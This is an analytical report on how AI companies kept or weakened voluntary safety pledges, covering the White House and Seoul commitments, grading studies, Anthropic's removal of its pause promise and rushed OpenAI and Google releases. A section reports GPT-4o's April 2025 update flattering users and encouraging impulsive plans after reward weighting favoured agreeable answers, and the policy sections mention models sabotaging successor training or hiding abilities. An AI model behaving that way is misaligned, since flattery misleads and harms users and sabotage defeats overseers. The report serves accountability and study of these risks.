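| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Invites scrutiny |
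| Help citizens understand AI | None | Cheap |

These results partly support the cynical guess that companies keep the promises that are easy to keep or good for business. Every company described what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to sell them. OpenAI got the point for this but not the one for reporting its models' limitations. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but it isn't clear that members shared any information about risks there.

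But cost explains only part of the pattern. Teaching the public about AI is cheap, but no company got the point for it. Companies have selfish reasons to protect their weights, which the White House text calls "core intellectual property", yet the promise to do so had the lowest average score of the eight. A better explanation may be that companies published whatever made them look good and wrote little about the rest.

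The scores are an imperfect measure of whether companies kept their promises, because they depend on what companies publish. A company earned a point if it published something specific enough to satisfy the scorers, who had no way to check that it was true. It could score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Suppose 12 of the 16 companies restrict access to their weights, but only four write about it publicly. The score would be 25%, although 75% of the companies had kept the promise.

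The need for secrecy partly excuses low scores on security, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each still earned two of the three points for protecting weights. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models, so the promise didn't really apply to them. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only the sixth promise, on reporting, committed companies to making information public, so a low score on another promise doesn't prove that a company broke it.

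The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anything. A company that had been paying outsiders for years to find flaws gets the same point as one that started because of the White House. The overall percentages count every indicator equally, and because seven indicators cover public reporting and only three cover protecting model weights, a company could leave its weights completely unprotected and still score 90%.

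The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues note that both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and suspect that the promises better fitted the first group's business practices. Inflection signed in the first group but scored only 37%, the same as several later signers. The other six early signers had the six highest scores, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of frontier models. So signing early probably mattered less than being a leading developer with people to write safety documents.

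### What Seoul added

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signers included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

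*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, repeats the White House promises in shortened form and adds a promise that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If a company could not do that, it would "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

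This promise is much more demanding than anything on the White House list, because keeping it could mean abandoning a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can make the promise easier to keep by setting them high. The text has some protections against this. Companies should take advice on the thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. A company may change its approach later, but it must publish its reasons.

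*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the pledge as more real than almost any alternative. But it warned that hardly anyone was reading the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had, so a company might publish a meaningless one without anyone noticing. Another complaint was that the commitments did not cover internal deployment, where much of the risk may lie.

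Most signers published something. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted 12 companies that had kept this promise and named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Neither list includes IBM or Samsung. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced over half of the existing frameworks that year. The Seoul deadline probably contributed to this, though the EU's legal duties for these developers also began in 2025.

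### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues did most of their work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, decides which are acceptable, and reduces them, and who is responsible. Frameworks scored from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment) on each criterion, with firm promises ("we will") scoring higher than loose ones ("we may consider").

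Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but they come from comparing a young industry with ones that have had decades to learn from accidents. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already written. A framework that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the 12 would score 54%, three times the median.

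The detailed results show how far the frameworks fall short of the Seoul text, which called for thresholds that someone could check. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help to a criminal is meaningful. OpenAI was more specific about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is met if a full generation of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. The Seoul text also called for outside advice on thresholds, but nearly every company scored zero for taking advice on how much risk to accept.

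Companies did a little better on the promise to stop. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% on it, and most of the others scored 25% or less. Even the top scorers' promises had gaps. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which does not commit it to act. Meta's promise applied to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta could argue that the promise no longer covered its own.

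Two companies rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some of their promises. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency and to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may notify" law enforcement, and it had dropped the promise of outside testing. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing the model's risks with those of competitors' models.

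Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The Seoul signers had promised to explain such changes publicly, so xAI and Google DeepMind seem to have broken at least that part of the pledge, though they may have had good reasons for simplifying the documents and their internal rules may be as strict as before. xAI's case looks worse because of the timing. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published the next month, left them out. A threshold doesn't protect the public if the company drops it once a model exceeds it, although xAI broke no final rule because the thresholds had only been in a draft.

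These grades measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document scores lower than a careless company with a well-written one. Companies outside the leading five developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Smaller companies may have found better practices, or they may find strict rules easy to promise because their models are far from the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

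### The retreat from promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, tries to grade what companies do as well as what they write. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI and hopes the index will create "reputational pressure". The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades.

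Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI scored 2.28, listed as a C in one place and a C+ in another, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework more than two years after signing in Seoul. The index lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as mostly in operation and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The rating of Anthropic's framework relies on the company's own answer to the institute's survey.

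The grades deserve some scepticism. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the panel includes several prominent people who are very worried about advanced AI, such as the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. The indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey, so a company loses marks partly for disagreeing with the institute. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they differed, whereas Stelling and colleagues published the reasoning behind every score.

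In the index's most important finding, its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to do so, and it now says only that it will consider a pause under certain conditions. The reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had backslid too. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar ones.

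This finding doesn't depend on the panel's opinions about AI. Using a different method, Stelling and colleagues had already found clauses in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under which a company's risk is measured against its competitors'. One reviewer for the index thought that Anthropic's retreat in particular had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Axios printed a reply from only one company, Mistral, which had come last but had not made the retreat. Mistral argued that the index is unfair to open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. It also said that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. That is a reasonable objection to parts of the grading, but it does not explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised.

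The retreat fits the idea that promises last longer when they are easier to keep. Publishing a framework takes staff time, and 12 of the 20 Seoul signers did it. A company that paused could lose its market position, and the four developers named in the index changed their promises as their models became more powerful. None of the three assessments measures how much any safeguard burdened a developer, though, so the evidence for this idea is limited to which promises lasted.

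The companies have an argument for taking competitors into account. If a rival has already released a model that can help with a cyberattack, a company that withholds a similar one loses customers and prevents few attacks. The Frontier Model Forum has made a similar point, warning that fixed thresholds could disadvantage companies whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

Small increases in risk can add up when companies measure themselves against each other. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to be 10% riskier than the other's latest. After ten releases, the newest model is about 2.6 times as risky as the one they started from. OpenAI's clause has conditions that should prevent this. The company must publicly acknowledge the change, must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.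 Two companies that both followed that last condition could not keep undercutting each other. But each would have to judge its rival's safeguards from the same patchy disclosures that made the White House promises so hard to grade.

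## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

Four developers weakened their promises to pause, and Anthropic's case is the best documented. Anthropic made its promise in 2023, applied the policy behind it to a new model in May 2025, and removed the promise nine months later with a long public explanation.

### The policy of September 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It was the first safety framework of its kind published by any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Holden Karnofsky had developed the basic idea that year with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

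The policy paired capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's models in 2023 needed only ASL-2. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3, with stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic described these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

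Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Anthropic's central promise, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Scaling means training more capable models, so the promise covered training as well as release.

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in version 2.0, in October 2024. If another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then have to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

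Anthropic loosened other rules too. The first version required a round of tests every three months, and a model that passed was supposed to fall short of the dangerous level by a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed some small lapses, which are listed in its record of policy updates (2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. Anthropic also extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that the old schedule produced rushed tests and that nobody could yet estimate such margins reliably.

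In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a more important commitment, to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. Under that rule, a company with ASL-3 models would already know which results called for ASL-4. Anthropic said dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It reached ASL-3 two months later.

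### Claude Opus 4 and the third level

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was unlikely to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, and more than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

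The main addition was a set of classifiers, filters that check the model's answers as well as users' requests. Anthropic also exempted some trusted users from the filters, paid outsiders to find ways around them, and watched for new methods of attack. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its network. For example, at one megabyte per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

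Karnofsky credits the policy with making the company's filters harder to defeat. Good filters needed work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave those departments a shared public goal. He is unsure whether the goal was worth all that effort, but it does seem to have changed what people at Anthropic worked on.

The evidence on security is weaker. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model weights. Anthropic argued that a weapon-maker was more likely to bypass the filters than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it. Karnofsky writes that some staff had thought ASL-3 was supposed to stop even those employees, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic would probably have met the narrower standard even without the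 limits on outgoing data.

Neither Anthropic's review of the policy nor Karnofsky's account mentions a delay to Claude Opus 4. The company had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, so it had at least seven months to prepare, and it described the burden on its operations as "reasonable". The policy led Anthropic to add safeguards, but this case does not show that the company would have delayed a finished product until they were ready.

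### Version 3.0

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations.

Anthropic's own promises differ most clearly from its recommendations to the industry for models that could help an expert team create new biological weapons. It recommends that every developer make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal such a model. This would probably require the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Anthropic promises only to extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to share specific threats and policy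 ideas with officials.

The new policy also covers sabotage, such as a model secretly interfering with the training of its successor, and AI that automates research. Williams and Freund note that it no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions hacking as an ability under assessment. Anthropic did not explain these removals.

In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals that the company grades itself on but calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that matched the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme at finding ways past its biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goals can also change. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development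 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October roadmap added a plan for a policy framework on the speed of AI research.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the case could be wrong. This is better than simply stating that a model is safe, because critics can challenge a particular claim.

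But Anthropic mostly judges itself. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the conclusions. In version 3.0, a highly capable model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Karnofsky admits that the threshold for requiring a review should ideally be lower. He defends the caution by arguing that a reviewer with access to secrets could do great damage with an unreasonable verdict, and that Anthropic had little experience with such reviews. The company was already running trial reviews when it published the policy.

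### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations involving competitors. Only two of them oblige Anthropic to delay a model.

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
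| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own highly capable models match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

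Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which a company is most tempted to cut corners. The first applies only if Anthropic is far enough ahead, and the second doesn't apply if even one close competitor is careless. If Anthropic had five close competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only about 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they were all careful, but companies disclose little about their safeguards.

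Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks that both its benefits and its drawbacks are small. He was reluctant to promise more because the company often can't tell how capable its rivals' internal models are.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, of 2 April, made clear that the company may pause even when the appendix doesn't require it. In the appendix to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer, a statement of intent with no condition that outsiders could check.

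Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can now request an external review and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. A model now reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity currently limits programmes to develop such weapons.

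The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, it is reached if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If better algorithms and more computing power normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold improvement, because gains multiply.

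Anthropic also decided that steady progress doesn't meet this second test, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI's help. Its argument is reasonable, since the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic uses the same threshold to define a highly capable model, so a stricter test for acceleration also postpones the point at which it must delay or get an outside review.

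Version 3.4 also changed who can read the full Risk Reports. All staff with ordinary clearance used to get them without redactions, but Anthropic now promises them to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth. It must tell the public when it has removed something. Version 3.4 was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page (2026) on 2 December. Anthropic had activated part of the policy by mid-November, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item that cites the Financial Times.

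### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for dropping the promise has four steps:

1. If one company pauses, others will continue to train and release models.
2. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace.
3. The company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. A pause by one company can therefore leave the world less safe.

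Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen, but that it looked likely enough to prepare for.

Rivals would almost certainly carry on at first, but Williams and Freund disagree with Karnofsky about whether a pause would then change anyone's mind. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted the collective action that the company says it wants. Karnofsky expects that it would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the two-company game is too hopeful a model, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause only as an opportunity.

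Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's experience with ASL-3. The old policy called for action once Anthropic could no longer show that a model was safe, which can be long before anyone can show that it is dangerous. A company that stopped at that point would have little evidence of danger to show a sceptical government. This is a good objection to an automatic pause at the first sign of doubt, but a weaker one if the evidence of danger is already clear. Karnofsky accepts that a company might then be right to pause even if others don't. He says he has a private document on the circumstances that would call for it.

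Whether careless developers would set the pace depends on who pauses and for how long. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for four. If the rival's speed doesn't change, Anthropic is still two months ahead when it resumes, and the next dangerous ability arrives four months later than it would have without the pause. If Anthropic pauses for nine months, the rival reaches that ability first, but still six months later than Anthropic would have. A leader can therefore gain some time for everyone before a less careful company takes the lead.

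Anthropic partly accepts this in the appendix, where it promises to delay while it is clearly ahead. But Mowshowitz, who thought in April 2026 that Anthropic was arguably in the lead, objects that the company is now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first. Under version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards only if another developer had passed a threshold or was about to. If Anthropic crosses one first, it is partly responsible for the pace.

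The claim about safety research also depends on the length of the pause. A company that paused for three months would keep its researchers, who could study its existing models. But Karnofsky thinks that ASL-4 and ASL-5 would have required protection against state-backed hackers, and that a company might have had to pause for years to achieve it soon. According to Anthropic, RAND considers its highest level of security "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from the national security community. A developer that released nothing new for years could easily lose the money and staff that its safety research depends on. The claim is therefore a fairly strong argument against the old policy but a weak one against shorter pauses.

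The conclusion also depends on how much danger Anthropic adds by continuing. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company didn't want to drop out if others went ahead and it wasn't "actually contributing any additional risk". The idea that it adds no risk is plausible for some kinds of misuse, because a terrorist who already has one capable model gains little from another. It is much less plausible for models that escape human control, since each new model is another chance for something to go wrong. If two models each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 4%.

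Mowshowitz fears that companies will use a worse rival as an excuse to go ahead no matter how great the risk. Almost every developer has such a rival to point to. OpenAI's framework also has a clause about rivals' weaker safeguards.

The argument gives Anthropic a good reason to drop a promise that might have required a pause of several years, but it doesn't explain why the company replaced that promise with so few binding commitments. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. Neither measure would have put the company far behind its rivals.

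### People who relied on the promise

The critics' main complaint is that people had acted on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, commented there on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not defend their models against state-backed hackers. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

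One written exchange shows the impression that employees gave. When somebody complained that the policy didn't specify when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and that Anthropic could always redraw them. His words allow that reading, but a reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken them as reassurance that the company would stop.

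Anthropic's defenders concede part of this. Karnofsky writes that it was easy to think the promise was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, although he was surprised by how few specific examples people could give of plans based on it. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought he and his colleagues had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this "pretty poor judgement". He also agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

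The promise had therefore benefited Anthropic before it became hard to keep. It also gave outsiders some power over the company. Williams and Freund argue that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the promise had force because dropping it was likely to provoke anger, as version 3.0 did. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks companies will make worse policies if people treat every loosening as dishonourable, and says he would have wanted a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected this reaction.

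The timing makes the complaint stronger. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas says that staff were discussing something similar that January. Outsiders heard of it only a year later, and until then they were relying on a promise that Karnofsky was trying to remove. Long internal debates are normal, and Mowshowitz says the board approved the new version only shortly before it appeared. Still, Anthropic could have warned people much earlier that it no longer thought an automatic pause was wise.

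### Honesty about a rule nobody expected to follow

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They describe three options for Anthropic if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about the danger. They prefer the third option, and had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Mowshowitz considers the change a broken promise, but he too thinks admitting it in advance was better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

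Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, adds that the old rule was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have badly hurt the business. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

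Removing the penalty may not have been the right remedy. Any rule with serious consequences tempts a company to decide that the rule doesn't apply. One common solution is to let an outsider decide, as American nuclear operators do when INPO's teams inspect their plants. Anthropic instead kept the decision and removed the penalty. Its staff may now find it easier to report honestly that a model is dangerous, but the report does less to stop the company from releasing it.

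On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold. This resembles xAI dropping its draft thresholds after Grok 4 exceeded them, but Anthropic's decision is easier to defend. It had been working on the new policy for about a year, and it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it thought the rules didn't require one.

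### Why the promise went in 2026

Anthropic and its staff gave three main reasons for the change: competition, the lack of regulation and unclear thresholds. Competition best explains why Anthropic removed the pause in particular, and both the new policy and Kaplan's remarks to TIME relied on it. But the competition wasn't new, and Karnofsky says he already knew that strong regulation was unlikely. He describes the change as mainly a correction of design flaws.

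Anthropic also blames an "anti-regulatory political climate" in its announcement. A federal law making every developer pause was unlikely, although California, New York and the EU had passed laws requiring safety frameworks. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. One of Karnofsky's critics on LessWrong wanted Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, instead of treating political will as outside the company's control.

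Unclear thresholds were a problem, as the long uncertainty over biological weapons shows, but they are a better reason to rewrite the thresholds than to drop the pause. In May 2025 Anthropic dealt with the same uncertainty by assuming the worst and adding safeguards. It could do so because the burden of ASL-3 was fairly light. At the higher levels the same caution might have stopped the company for years, so the burden of the safeguards seems to have mattered more than the uncertainty.

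There is little evidence that government pressure led Anthropic to remove the promise, although its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in the same month. Discussion of the new policy had begun a year earlier, and the dispute was about how the government could use Anthropic's models, not about pausing. Government pressure could have affected when Anthropic announced the policy, but neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky gives it as a reason.

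Money probably had more influence. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the highest thresholds within two years, so the promise could soon have become extremely expensive. A commenter on LessWrong complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the financial conflicts of interest, since Amodei and, through his marriage, Karnofsky stood to become billionaires when the company went public. These conflicts don't make their argument wrong, and a company that cared only about money could have kept the popular promise until the last moment. Anthropic removed the promise before it had to choose between a pause and a launch, so nobody can know whether the company would have kept it.

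Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep finding reasons not to pause, but promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for a long time at real cost. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

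## Releases that came before the safety work was finished

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise could delay a launch. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each released a model whose safety work looked rushed, incomplete or unpublished. Anthropic feared its highest safety levels might take years, but the work missing from these releases would have taken less time. OpenAI needed to test for longer and add a check it had not thought to include, while Google and xAI needed at least to publish a report on time.

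### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people familiar with the matter told the Post that safety staff felt pressure to hurry because leaders had already set the launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

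GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, according to the Sun Journal. The framework called for specialist biologists and outside auditors if the risks seemed high enough. Employees expected the model to pass, but they complained that the company had treated the process as an afterthought. The newspaper's account gives no reason to think that a longer test would have stopped the launch. Still, a test works as a safeguard only if a bad result can change the launch date, and changing the date is harder after the company has sent out invitations.

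A short test can also mislead a company that is acting in good faith. Suppose a model has many serious flaws and a red team finds them at random, averaging one a week. The team has a 63% chance of finding at least one in a week and a 95% chance in three. More than a third of one-week tests would therefore find none of the flaws.

OpenAI faced the same complaint a year later. In April 2025, TechBriefly (2025) relayed a report that testers would have less than a week to test o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. One tester, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, blamed demand for the model and called the hurry "reckless". Employees and testers who complain anonymously to journalists are probably less happy than their colleagues, but the two reports describe much the same problem.

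### The update that flattered users

That same month OpenAI changed GPT-4o in a way that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank for a corporate statement.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began sending the update to ChatGPT users |
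| Friday 25 April | Finished the rollout and started watching early use |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed explanation |

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had not included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made their work part of the launch process.

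This omission is surprising because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that the company had released a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined to make the model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's answers on several measures and trains it to produce answers with higher totals. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

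Suppose, for example, that an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66, but if they count for 50%, the flattering answer does, by 0.75 to 0.65. The two answers tie when user ratings count for a third, so two modest changes that each look harmless could together lead the model to favor flattering answers.

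Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style, and none of them specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results from its user trial over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". The trial was particularly bad at catching sycophancy because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI had used similar evidence to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked.

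OpenAI said it launched the update because users liked it, which was also a commercial reason. There is no sign that OpenAI knowingly released a harmful update, but people it employed to flag problems had warned it about the update, and the old version still worked well.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected hardly anyone to notice.

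### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google still had not published the card a week later.

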